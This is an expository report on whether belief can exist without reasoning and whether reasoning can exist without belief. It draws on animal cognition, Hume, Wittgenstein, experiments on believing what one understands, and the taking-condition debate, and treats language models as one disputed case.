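# Whether belief can be told apart from reasoning, and what animal belief shows about AI systems

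## What belief and reasoning are, and the two questions about them

When a dog waits at the front door around the hour its owner usually comes home, people say it believes its owner is coming. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When one tells a traveller that the train leaves at six, some people say it believes this too. Philosophers of mind have long asked what belief is, how it relates to reasoning, and which creatures or machines have either. Psychologists and computer scientists now work on these questions as well.

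If the dog believes that its owner is on the way, it takes that to be true and waits because of it. If the model believes that the train leaves at six, it takes that to be true and doesn't merely produce a sentence with that meaning. The evidence about the dog comes from its behaviour, while the evidence about the model comes mainly from its words. Vogt (2025), in *AI and Mental States*, compares a hunting cat with an AI system. The cat stalks as if there were a mouse over there but cannot answer a question about it, whereas the AI system answers in words but is an artefact.

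Few people would say that the dog reasoned its way to the door. Some conclude from this that belief in general is a state that arrives before any thinking starts, while reasoning is computation, and that a machine could therefore reason without believing anything. Whether this follows depends on what the words mean, and several have a technical sense that differs from the everyday one.

### Belief

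Belief is the state of taking something to be so, whether or not one is thinking of it. This is close to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), and most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that there is a coffee mug on the desk. In everyday English, "I believe the shop is open" usually signals some doubt, while "I believe that there is a God" signals faith. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this double use probably explains some of scientists' reluctance to use the word; cognitive psychologists often write "expectations" or "credences" instead. As used in this report, "belief" implies neither doubt nor faith.

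A belief is always a belief *that* something is so. What follows the "that" is a proposition, which can be true or false and which different sentences can express. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", for example, express the same proposition. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude, meaning a state directed at a proposition. Hope and fear are propositional attitudes too, so one person can believe that the train will be late while another hopes it will and a third fears it will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts these attitudes into belief-like and desire-like ones by their "direction of fit". A belief ought to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. So to credit the dog with a belief is to say that it has got something right or wrong. If its owner has flown to Lisbon and the dog believes that she is coming,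 it is mistaken, but if it only wants her to come, it is disappointed rather than mistaken.

Philosophers also distinguish a standing belief from an "occurrent" one, which is in mind now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has the occurrent belief only when the thought crosses his mind, which is rarely, but he holds the standing belief the whole time, even when he is asleep. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, writing in 1740, treated beliefs chiefly as occurrences. The distinction matters for the idea that beliefs "arrive". When someone on a bus suddenly thinks that the stove is still on, they may have formed a new belief or recalled an old one, and the two can feel much the same.

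A further kind of belief, usually called tacit or implicit, already ties belief to reasoning. Most people believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and fewer than eleven, though hardly anyone has stored the whole list. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that people tacitly believe whatever they could quickly derive from their explicit beliefs. If so, part of what a person believes depends on what that person can infer. This does not show that every believer must be able to infer, since a creature that could derive nothing might still have explicit beliefs, though it would believe much less than we do.

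### Reasoning, computation and association

Reasoning, or inference, is a process that moves from things taken or supposed to be true to a conclusion drawn from them. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, distinguishes it from an argument, which is a set of propositions, some labelled premises and one the conclusion. An argument can exist without anyone reasoning through it. A woman makes an inference when she remembers that it rained last night and, knowing that rain wets the streets, comes to believe that the streets are wet. Inference can also end in an intention, as when she intends to go to Paris, believes that if she goes she will buy a ticket, and so forms the intention to buy one.

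The definition includes "or supposed" because people often reason from things they do not believe, to see where those things lead. A chess player who thinks "if I take that pawn, she takes my knight" is reasoning from a move the player has not made and may never make.

Computation is the rule-governed transformation of states that carry information, whether or not anyone is aware of it. A pocket calculator computes when it turns "12 × 12" into "144". On the standard view in psychology, the human visual system also computes when it builds a three-dimensional scene from two flat retinal images, though the person notices none of the steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) describes several rival accounts of what makes a physical object compute, only some of which require its states to represent anything. The definition used here also requires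 representation.

Association is a learned link between events or responses that does not depend on one being evidence for the other. Someone who has heard "salt and pepper" often enough will think of pepper on hearing "salt", even though salt is not evidence of pepper. In the textbook case, Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell after it had repeatedly accompanied meat powder.

An association and a belief can produce the same behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* gives the example of a child whose father makes dinner as soon as he gets home. The child might come to associate the thought that Daddy is home with the thought of dinner, or might come to believe that if Daddy is home, dinner will come soon. Either way, the child runs to the table, but only the belief can be true or false or serve as a premise. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum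 (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, propose telling the two apart by what it takes to change the behaviour. Evidence changes an inference, so someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that all the yellow ones were an elaborate prank, will stop concluding that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. An association changes only when the two things repeatedly occur without each other. One could test the child by saying that Daddy has already eaten and seeing whether the child still runs to the table. A dog can't be told this, which is a large part of why experiments on animals are hard to design and even harder to interpret.

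These links can hold between whole thoughts as well as between sights and sounds. Boghossian's example is a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks that there is much suffering in the world. The second thought reliably follows the first and is related to it in content, but he does not infer it from the first.

### A state and a process

Belief is a state, a way that something is, which can last unchanged for years, whereas reasoning is a process that takes place in stages. *The process of inference* describes an approach in which philosophers first explain belief states and then identify inferences with certain processes of revising those states.

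Matthew Boyle and Pamela Hieronymi have argued that believing is itself an act or activity of the believer. Koziolek (2018), in *Belief as an Act of Reason*, treats the opposing view, that belief is a mental state, as the orthodoxy, and adds that most philosophers assume it, often without argument. *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing* defends the orthodoxy in part, arguing that an account can keep the believer at its centre, as Boyle and Hieronymi want, and still call belief a state. Some philosophers also deny that inferring is a process, on the ground that processes take time and drawing a conclusion does not. This report follows the majority in treating belief as a state and inferring as a process.

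Very little follows from the difference in kind, though. Being scarred is a state and healing is a process, and no skin is scarred without having healed. Being tall is a state too, and it has nothing to do with running. So "belief is a state and reasoning is a process" leaves it open whether the two depend on each other. What philosophers actually dispute is whether either can exist without the other, and that makes two questions:

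- Can something believe without reasoning?
- Can something reason without believing?

Whether belief can exist without reasoning and whether reasoning can exist without belief are separate questions. Some creatures might have beliefs but never draw a conclusion, even if all reasoning has to start from beliefs. It might instead be possible to reason without having beliefs, but not to have beliefs without reasoning.

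Each question has an easy version, whose answer is uncontroversial, and a hard one. A woman who looks at her desk and sees a mug believes that a mug is there, and most people would say that she did not infer it. So at least some beliefs form without reasoning. It is much less clear that there could be a believer that never reasons and cannot. Similarly, the chess player shows that reasoning can start from something the reasoner does not believe. But she still has many other beliefs, including some about how knights move, and her reasoning would reach no conclusion without them. The hard version of this question is whether a system with no beliefs at all could reason. The dog and the language model matter because people offer them as cases of the hard versions.

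Crossing the two distinctions gives four possibilities, here with the examples people usually reach for.

| | Reasons, or at least computes | Does not reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes** | An adult human | A dog, on one view |
| **Does not believe** | A calculator; on one view, a language model | A stone |

Each of these entries can be disputed, even the human one. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland hold that "belief" belongs to a mistaken folk theory of the mind and will be abandoned, just as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning released. If they are right, the upper row is empty. Few philosophers agree, and the rest of the discussion assumes that people do believe things.

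Two philosophers' views would change the dog's place in the table. Donald Davidson argued that belief requires language, which would move the dog down a row. Hilary Kornblith would move it to the left, judging by what he wrote about the piping plover, a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. Once a plover has learned that a particular animal is harmless, it stops feigning injury for that animal. Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird combines what it perceives with stored information about the past. Boghossian disagrees because he holds that reasoning, in the sense that matters to the theory of knowledge, is something the thinker controls and is responsible for.

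The calculator certainly computes, but whether it reasons depends on whether computation is enough for reasoning. The words "or at least computes" in the table obscure that question. Boghossian rules machines out because nobody holds a calculator responsible for reasoning badly, and he also requires that a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion. Anyone who drops these requirements and counts computation as reasoning must accept that the dog reasons too, since a dog's visual system computes as surely as a human's does. The dog is then no longer an example of belief without reasoning. The argument that began with the dog at the door therefore works only if the standard for reasoning is strict for the dog and lenient for the machine.

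The calculator's row is also open to some dispute. Dennett accepted that on his theory a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs, though a calculator is far less sophisticated than that.

Language models are the most disputed case. Murray Shanahan, whom Vogt quotes, holds that they are not the kind of thing that has beliefs, and that talk of what "the AI believes" treats a statistical model of text as if it were a person. By contrast, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that almost all the theories of belief it considers suggest that language agents, which are systems built around a language model, can have beliefs. Data alone may not settle the matter. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concedes that a sceptic could accept that ascribing beliefs to a model predicts its behaviour and still deny that it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026)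 gives the underlying reason, that no theory of belief is universally accepted.

On the most permissive account of computation, an object computes whenever someone can match its successive physical states to the steps of a computation, so even a stone computes. If someone labels the rising temperatures of a stone in the morning sun alternately "0" and "1", the stone has carried out the computation of a logic gate that keeps flipping its own output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computation describes both this account and stricter ones, which require each state to cause the next. The stone doesn't meet that requirement, because the sun causes its changes in temperature. *Does Every Physical System Compute?* says it is preposterous that rocks and chairs should compute in the same sense as a computer. That seems right, and even if a stone does compute in the permissive sense,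 that brings it no closer to reasoning.

### Four readings of "pre-mental"

People who think that belief comes before thinking sometimes call belief "pre-mental", which is not an established term in philosophy or psychology. A related term, "subdoxastic", is established and describes informational states that fall short of belief, but J. Robert Thompson counts those states as mental and related to belief. "Pre-mental" could mean at least four things, with very different consequences.

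It could mean *before reflection*. The claim is then true and fairly harmless, since nobody deliberates about whether there is a mug on the desk, and the standard definition of belief requires no reflection. But much inference is unreflective too, so lack of reflection does not separate belief from reasoning. The woman who remembers the rain, for example, concludes that the streets are wet without asking herself whether one follows from the other.

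*Before language* is a claim about which creatures have beliefs and the order in which children acquire belief and speech. This is the reading that Davidson and his opponents disagree about. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most current theories of belief allow for belief in infants and animals. But a creature without words might both believe and reason, so this reading does not show that the dog's belief came without reasoning either.

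Reasoning can also happen *below awareness*, leaving a person with a belief and no idea how she got it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a reader so absorbed in Descartes that she does not consciously notice the apartment door open and shut. A moment later she comes to believe that her roommate is home. The landlord is usually the one who comes in, but the landlord is abroad this week. Mere association would have made her think of the landlord, so the most likely explanation is that she combined the sound with what she knew and drew the conclusion without being aware of it.

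The same authors cite a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues that points the same way. Subjects saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, then "p" for 50 milliseconds, hidden between masking images so that they did not consciously see it. This made the conclusion "q" easier for them to process. A hidden "q" did not make "p" easier to process, although the opening statement had brought both to mind, so simple association is a poor explanation. Processing "q" more easily falls short of believing that q, but the result makes it hard to argue that a belief that seemed to come from nowhere was therefore not inferred.

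The last reading is that belief is only a habit and not mental at all. On this reading, the dog goes to the door at six much as a person who has moved house reaches for where the light switch used to be. This conflicts with the usual view, which defines a propositional attitude as a mental state. Some philosophers do hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so, which can sound like habit, but they mean this as an account of what it is to have the mental state. Tamar Gendler coined "alief" for an intermediate case, automatic states that do not respond to evidence as beliefs do, but these are still mental. Someone who insists that the dog has only a habit may be right, but then the dog has no belief about its owner and cannot serve as an example of believing without reasoning.

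## The view that beliefs arrive without being reasoned to

Hume also explained belief by habit in *Of the nature of the idea or belief*, but he took belief to be fully mental. The chapter is from his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which is still the best-known source for the idea that people form beliefs without reasoning to them.

### Custom and feeling in Hume

Hume began from the fact that people can understand claims they reject. If someone says that Caesar died in his bed, a listener who knows this is false still forms the same ideas as the speaker. So belief can't be an extra idea that the disbeliever lacks. On Hume's theory, the mind contains impressions, such as the sight of a flame, and ideas, which are copies of impressions. An idea can gain or lose strength, as a shade of red can brighten, but any other change turns it into the idea of something else. So only the strength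 of the idea can distinguish a believer from a disbeliever, and Hume defined a belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression".

Hume, in *Of the causes of belief*, traced this liveliness to custom. A woman who sees a flame for the first time can conclude nothing about heat. Once she has often met the two together, seeing a flame across the room makes her believe that it is hot. She takes no new step of reasoning, or at least Hume reported that he was never conscious of one. If she merely thinks of a flame, the thought of heat still follows, but she doesn't come to believe that anything nearby is hot. Belief therefore needs both a habit and something present to trigger it. Hume's own example is a traveller who stops at the edge of a river. He does not call to mind people who have drowned, because the thought of water leads to sinking, and sinking to suffocating,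 before he has time to reflect. Hume explained what animals learn to expect in the same way.

Liveliness is a poor mark of belief, though, because fiction is often livelier to readers than history. People weep over Anna Karenina and feel nothing about the Treaty of Utrecht, whereas Hume claimed that someone who reads a book as true history pictures its characters more vividly than someone who reads it as a romance. Hume was himself dissatisfied with his account. In an appendix of 1740 he admitted that he could hardly find a word for the feeling he meant, and that "vivacity", "firmness" and "steadiness" only came near it. According to *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief*, he later held that beliefs are ideas with a distinctive feeling, which people can identify only by noticing it in themselves. Even this version covers only beliefs that are in mind at the moment, so it leaves out Harry's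 belief about plaid ties while he is asleep.

Hume's other argument is about doubting one's own judgement. Anyone who reaches a conclusion should remember that they have made mistakes before and lower their confidence a little. But their estimate of how often they go wrong could also be mistaken, which calls for another reduction, and so on without end. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume held that these reductions must eventually leave no confidence at all. Yet people who can find no fault in the argument go on believing as before. If belief were only a kind of thinking, the argument would have destroyed it, so Hume concluded that belief belongs more to the "sensitive" than to the "cogitative" part of our nature, meaning that it is closer to feeling than to thinking.

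Hume's mathematics is wrong, because endless reductions need not add up to a total loss. Suppose a merchant is 90 per cent sure of a sum. Doubt about her accuracy takes off ten points, doubt about that doubt takes off five, and each further doubt takes off half as much as the one before. However long she continues, she loses less than twenty points and stays more than 70 per cent sure. So a belief made of thought alone could survive Hume's argument, and the survival of our beliefs is weaker evidence that belief is a matter of feeling than he supposed. He was still right that people keep their beliefs even when they can find no fault in the reasoning against them. His explanation, that long and strained reflection has little effect on the mind, is plausible whether or not the reasoning is sound.

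None of this sets belief against reasoning, although people often cite Hume as if it did. In a footnote, Hume wrote that we infer a cause immediately from its effect, and called this "a true species of reasoning" and the strongest kind. Elsewhere he wrote that "all probable reasoning is nothing but a species of sensation". He grouped both belief and reasoning about matters of fact with feeling. If custom is mere association, as a modern reader may object, then the traveller at the river did not infer anything. But in that case most of what Hume counted as human reasoning about the world was not inference either, and the traveller is in the same position as the dog.

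### Animal faith and animal certainty

The philosopher Santayana (1923) argued in *Scepticism and animal faith* that belief in the existence of anything at all is instinctive. In his view, the mind is immediately aware only of an image, such as a dark shape. To take the shape for something that exists is to give it surroundings, a past and a future, none of which the image contains. Animals supply these because they are hungry and hunted, and so treat whatever they notice as a possible meal or danger. Santayana called this "animal faith" and thought that every belief rests on it, including a person's belief in her own existence.

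Santayana's argument shows at most that people can't prove such beliefs, not that they reach them without reasoning. A gambler may reason at length to a conclusion that no evidence supports, and a schoolboy may believe Pythagoras's theorem out of habit although it has a proof. The faith Santayana describes is also very general. It might explain the dog's belief that there are solid things in the world, but not its belief that its owner comes home at six.

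Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, notes from the last years of his life, has a similar theme. Wittgenstein was responding to G. E. Moore, who claimed to know for certain, for example, that he had a body and that the earth had existed for many years. In section 359 Wittgenstein says that he wants to conceive of this certainty as "something animal", beyond being justified or unjustified. In section 475 he proposes to regard the human being as a primitive creature that has instinct but does not reason, and adds that language did not emerge from reasoning. He also remarks that a squirrel does not infer by induction that it will need stores next winter too.

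Moyal-Sharrock (2013), in *Wittgenstein's Razor*, takes these remarks to mean that our basic certainties are ways of acting. A child reaches for her milk and her mother without first checking that they exist. Because she never checked, she can't have checked wrongly, and on this reading that is also why her certainty is not knowledge. Nor is it an attitude to a proposition, though philosophers can later put it into words ("there are other people").

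If Moyal-Sharrock is right, these certainties are not beliefs in the sense of taking something to be so, and therefore cannot serve as examples of belief without reasoning. Some readers of Wittgenstein disagree with her, but even if these certainties are beliefs, they are unusual in that nobody ordinarily questions them. A dog's expectation that its owner will arrive is much more ordinary. It can be wrong on any given evening, and it could fade if the owner changed her hours.

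### Believing at will

If someone offers a woman a thousand pounds to believe that it is raining when she can see that it is dry, she cannot form the belief just by deciding to, as she could raise her arm. Cases like this can make belief seem like something that happens to people.

*Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* contrasts two explanations of the inability to believe at will. For Hume, human beliefs just happen not to respond to the will, and other creatures might have been different. Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that the inability follows from what belief is, because beliefs, in his phrase, aim at truth. If someone could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she would know that she could. But to regard a state as her belief, she must take it to represent how things are, and she could hardly do that while knowing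 she had produced it without any concern for the truth.

Many philosophers think this argument fails as it stands. Jonathan Bennett imagined a community, the Credamites, who can make themselves believe something and who forget they did so as soon as they have the belief. Their situation doesn't seem contradictory. Williams may still be right that nobody could do this while fully aware throughout, which is closer to what he meant.

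Whichever explanation is correct, a belief can be both involuntary and reasoned. A shopkeeper who hopes for a profit might add up the year's accounts and find a loss. She chose to do the sum, but she didn't choose the result, and she can't now choose to believe that she made money. She still reached her conclusion by reasoning. If every involuntary belief counted as unreasoned, hardly anyone would ever have reasoned to a belief.

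The shopkeeper's inability looks like a sign that she is reasoning properly, and Pamela Hieronymi's account of belief explains why. To believe that the shop made a loss is to have settled the question of whether it did, and only considerations that bear on that question can settle it. The thousand pounds in the other case is a reason to want to believe that it is raining, but it has no bearing on whether it is. On her view, belief is involuntary because it responds only to reasons that bear on whether it is true, unlike hiccups, which don't respond to reasons at all.

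### Whether understanding a statement means believing it

In the fourth of his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes divided judgement between the intellect, which presents an idea, and the will, which then affirms it, denies it or does neither. Spinoza rejected this division in his *Ethics* (1677). He held that to have an idea is already to affirm it, and that people doubt or reject it only when another idea conflicts with it. In his example, a child who imagines a winged horse, and perceives nothing that rules the horse out, will believe it is there.

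If Spinoza was right, people hold a vast number of beliefs they never inferred, because they believe whatever they understand and only afterwards think about it and reject what is false. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert saw that Descartes's and Spinoza's views make different predictions about people who are too busy to think. Interrupting them should leave them undecided if Descartes was right, but believing what they understood if Spinoza was.

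In a 1990 experiment by Gilbert, Krull and Malone, students read invented definitions of words said to be from the Hopi language, such as "a monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded soon afterwards and the students had to press a button, which distracted them while they were taking in the verdict. Later they had to say which definitions had been true. The interruption barely affected their accuracy on true statements, which was 55 per cent without it and 58 per cent with it. For false statements, accuracy fell from 55 to 35 per cent, and the share that students wrongly called true rose from 21 to 33 per cent.

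In 1993 Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested whether statements marked as false could still affect decisions. Participants read reports of two robberies in which the false statements were printed in red. For some participants these statements made a crime seem worse, and for others they made it seem milder. Half of all participants also had to watch for a particular digit among numbers moving across the screen. Those who could concentrate recommended prison terms of about seven years after reading the damning statements and about six after the milder ones. Distracted participants recommended about eleven years after the damning statements and six after the milder ones. They sentenced the robber much as if they believed the damning statements, even though these were marked as false.

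Both results fit Spinoza's view, but the first allows for another explanation. People learn almost nothing from being told that a monishna is *not* a star, so they have little to remember. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) therefore included statements that are informative when false, such as "This person owns a television", which is more informative if false than if true. Interruption harmed memory for falsity only when the false version was uninformative. In a further experiment, people recognised words implied by a statement faster when they had been told the statement was true than when they did not know whether it was true. If understanding a statement meant believing it, they should have been equally fast in both cases.

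The questions in such experiments may also lead people to answer "true". Street and Richardson (2015) compared participants who had to answer "true" or "false" with others who could say that they were unsure. The bias towards belief appeared only when people had to choose. Most of what people tell one another is true, so someone who has forgotten the verdict and must guess has good reason to guess "true", whether or not they believed the statement earlier.

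Prior knowledge also matters. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann found in 2009 that distraction did not stop people from rejecting falsehoods on subjects they knew well. Vorms, Harris, Topf and Hahn (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible definitions. People showed no bias towards treating the implausible ones as true, and seemed to store them as false from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone first accepts whatever they understand, because if that were so, plausibility should matter only later.

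Eric Mandelbaum defends a strong form of this view. In "Thinking Is Believing" (2014), he argues that merely entertaining a proposition is enough to believe it, and that accepting is passive and automatic while rejecting takes effort. Part of his evidence is that people can keep a belief after its basis has been discredited. In a 1975 experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people invented scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. After learning that the scores were invented, those with high scores still rated their ability higher than those with low scores did. Mandelbaum also allows that a person can hold contradictory beliefs in different parts of the mind, so she may sincerely reject a statement and still have a belief in it that affects what she does.

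That last point makes the view hard to disprove. If a person can believe a statement while denying it, remembering that it is false and acting accordingly, very little could count as evidence that she does not believe it. The suicide-note experiment shows that beliefs can be hard to remove, but not that people form them just by understanding something. The participants had good reason to trust the scores at first, since an experimenter had given them, and some may have thought up explanations for their success that they still believed after learning the scores were false.

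On balance, the universal claim looks false, but when people lack relevant knowledge and attention, false statements often influence them as true ones would. This gives some support to the idea that beliefs can form without deliberation. However, the experiments all used verbal statements or asked people to judge them, so they provide little direct evidence about dogs.

### Intuitive and reflective beliefs

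Dan Sperber's 1997 paper "Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs" offers a compromise between the two sides by distinguishing two kinds of belief. Intuitive beliefs are those that people hold without attending to any reasons for them, as when someone sees that it is raining and takes it to be so. Reflective beliefs are those that people hold because of some further belief about them. A schoolgirl may believe that space is curved because her physics teacher said so and she believes the teacher is reliable. She may not fully understand what the claim means, which would be strange for a belief that it is raining.

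The distinction fits much of the evidence. Hume's traveller has an intuitive belief about the river, and the dog has one about its owner, if it has a belief at all. Spinoza's description suits these beliefs better than it suits the girl's belief that space is curved, because she can regard that idea as something her teacher says before she accepts it.

But Sperber described intuitive beliefs as the products of spontaneous and unconscious perception *and inference*. The believer may have inferred such a belief without needing to think about her reasons. So calling the dog's belief intuitive describes how it seems, or would seem, to the dog, and leaves open how the dog formed it.

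### What happens below awareness

Hume's evidence that belief arises without any new reasoning was that he never noticed himself doing any. This is weak evidence if reasoning can happen unnoticed, as it apparently did for the reader who heard the door and came to believe that her roommate was home. Hume himself says that past experience acts on the traveller by a "secret operation", without the traveller ever thinking of it. Since he accepted that this process was hidden, he could not rule out hidden inference merely because he had not observed it.

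A defender of Hume can answer that a hidden process need not be an inference. For example, the visual system of the woman who sees a mug on her desk may have computed a great deal, but she had no beliefs about the light on her retinas from which to infer that the mug was there. Perhaps many beliefs are formed this way, without premises.

The comparison with vision is less helpful than it seems, because something can look a certain way to a person who doesn't believe it is that way. A stick half under water looks bent even to an adult who knows about refraction, but her knowledge keeps her from believing that it is bent. So a belief that forms as soon as someone looks may still depend on background knowledge, even if she becomes aware of that knowledge only when it conflicts with what she sees.

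Whether a new belief has to be inferred may depend on how the mind stores beliefs. Suppose a hiker learns that a mountain is five kilometres further north than she thought. Her beliefs about its distance from the river, the coast and the oasis change at once too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two explanations. If the mind stores beliefs as something like sentences, she has to infer each of the new distances from the old ones. If it stores them as something like a map, moving the mountain changes all the distances together, with no further inference. Both would feel the same to her, so introspection can't show whether a belief was inferred. Researchers have to look at what changes the belief, in both people and animals.

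### Whether belief must answer to evidence

Beliefs respond to evidence in a way that sensations do not, which is a problem for anyone who classes belief as a sensation. If a man says that the bank is closed, it makes sense to ask for his evidence, and he will normally stop believing it if he learns that the bank is open. Nobody asks him for evidence of his toothache, and it does not go away when he learns that his teeth are healthy.

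Flores argues in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?* that part of what makes an attitude a belief is that the person who holds it has the capacity to revise it rationally when evidence bears on it. Her argument starts from what people use the concept of belief for. They use it partly to tell which of another person's attitudes they could change by offering evidence, and which they could change only by pressure or charm. If "belief" refers to the attitudes that evidence can change, then an attitude that evidence could never change is not a belief. By this test, imagining is not believing. A teacher marking essays can imagine all afternoon that she is on a tropical holiday without making any mistake, but if she *believed* it, the essays in front of her ought to change her mind.

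An obvious objection is that many people hold on to beliefs whatever the evidence. Flores replies that they may have the capacity to respond to evidence while something, such as fatigue or fear, prevents them from using it. She tests this on delusions, the hardest case. Patients often go to some trouble to avoid evidence against a delusion, which would be pointless if the evidence could have no effect. Many also give up their delusions in cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works partly by examining the evidence. This is good support for the claim that *many* deluded patients can respond to evidence, but there may be some who cannot. Flores accepts that she would have to deny that a completely unrevisable attitude is a belief, even if it guided action and speech just as beliefs do. Eric Schwitzgebel and Aaron Zimmerman would rather adjust the concept of belief to include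 such attitudes. Flores suggests that they might instead be certainties of the kind Wittgenstein described, which are not beliefs.

Animals can meet her requirement, because it involves neither language nor reflection, and the updating may take place outside awareness. Honeybees learn from another bee's dance where pollen is, and seem to correct their mental maps. Caterpillars, by contrast, follow a fixed routine that new information does not change. They climb trees towards the light to find food, and if someone places a lamp at the foot of the tree, they climb down and starve. Recent experiments test the same requirement in chimpanzees by examining whether they revise their choices when they get better evidence.

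Flores also excludes attitudes that change only through association, since a single piece of evidence can be enough to change a belief. Hume had already admitted that people sometimes learn a cause from one careful experiment. He answered that they rely on a more general habit, built up over a lifetime, of expecting like causes to have like effects. On his account, custom can therefore explain some learning from a single case. A rat that falls ill once after tasting a new food will also avoid that taste afterwards, and psychologists usually class this as association. Speed alone therefore can't distinguish belief from association. A better sign of belief is whether the creature considers what the new information is evidence for and changes its other expectations to match.

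Philosophers who call belief active ask for more than this. Hieronymi holds that people are answerable for their beliefs because in believing something they have settled a question, and so can fairly be asked for their reasons. Matthew Boyle similarly treats a rational person's belief as an exercise of her reason for as long as she holds it, not a product of earlier reasoning. These accounts suit adults well, but they would exclude the dog if they applied to every believer, since it cannot give its reasons to anyone. Flores holds that it makes sense to assess whether an animal's belief fits its evidence, but not to blame the animal if it doesn't.

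Her weaker requirement still casts doubt on the idea that belief is wholly independent of reasoning. Any particular belief can arrive without inference, as the belief about the mug presumably does, but a creature that has beliefs must be able to revise them. If revising a belief in the light of evidence is a form of reasoning, then no creature could have beliefs without being able to reason, and the answer to the hard version of the question about belief without reasoning is no. If reasoning requires something more, such as recognising that the evidence supports the conclusion, then a bee might have beliefs and revise them in the light of evidence without ever reasoning.

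## What makes a process reasoning, and whether computation is enough

Some philosophers hold that reasoners must recognise that their evidence supports the conclusion. Others require only that one state lead to another in the right way, which might also happen in a bee or a machine.

### The taking condition

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) began with the example of rain and wet streets. The woman's inference is quick and takes little effort, but it is conscious and something she does. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divides thinking into a fast, automatic "System 1" and a slow, effortful "System 2". Boghossian placed the rain example between them, at "System 1.5", and limited his account to reasoning at that level or above.

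His proposal, known as the taking condition, is that whoever infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. The gloomy man who thinks of the world's suffering whenever he has fun does not meet the condition, because he does not regard his fun as evidence of suffering.

In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) collect the main considerations in favour of the condition before rejecting it. People experience inferring as something they do, not something that happens to them. It would be very odd for someone to infer from his horoscope that he will pass a test while judging that horoscopes have no bearing on tests. Nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem in one step from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Boghossian's explanation is that, without a proof or someone's word for it, nobody can see that the axioms support the theorem.

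If the condition covers all reasoning, it excludes not only calculators but also any animal that has no idea of one thing supporting another.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

The simplest way to understand "taking" is as a further belief, that the premises support the conclusion. A dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows why this leads to trouble. Achilles has written three statements from a proof of Euclid's in his notebook:

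- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet that Z must be true if they are, and it challenges Achilles to use logic to make it accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept this conditional, and the Tortoise agrees, provided that he writes it down as C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." But someone could accept A, B and C and still not see that Z must be true if they are, so Achilles has to add D: "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." The same doubt applies to the longer list, so he has to add E. Some months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

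The Tortoise grants every premise Achilles asks for but never draws the conclusion, and adding another premise cannot make it do so. The woman would be in the same position if she needed, as a third premise, the belief that her first two support her conclusion. She would then need a fourth belief, that the three together support the conclusion, and so on, and would never get as far as choosing her shoes. *Inferential Seemings* draws the lesson that someone's appreciation that the premises support the conclusion has to guide the inference without becoming another premise.

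Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that the regress comes back even if the woman is following a rule and a rule is not a premise. If she has in mind a general rule that all steps of a certain kind are acceptable, she has to recognise that the step from rain to wet streets is of that kind and conclude that it is acceptable, which is another inference. If she instead has a specific permission for this one step, she must have worked it out from something general, because she can make endlessly many such steps and can't have stored a permission for each. Working it out again takes an inference. The problem remains even if all this happens below awareness, because a brain can't complete an infinite series of inferences any more than a person can.

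### Attempts to stop the regress

Defenders of the condition have tried to explain taking as something less than a belief. *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* (Melis, 2026) reviews several versions. Boghossian himself later appealed to intuition, meaning that the reasoner has a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Christopher Peacocke proposes a special kind of attitude, and Matthew Boyle proposes a state less than explicit belief but more than a blind mechanism.

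Melis doubts that any of these avoid the regress, for a reason he takes from the philosopher Eric Marcus. The regress arises if the reasoner has to accept, in any way, that the premises support the conclusion. If an inference is legitimate only when some attitude makes it so, that attitude will also need something to make it legitimate.

The objection seems slightly too strong. McHugh and Way point out that an intuition can arguably justify other states without needing justification itself, much as seeing a mug does. An intuition might therefore end the demand for justification, but it would not explain how the reasoner gets to the conclusion, since the Tortoise could have the most vivid impression that Z follows and still not accept Z.

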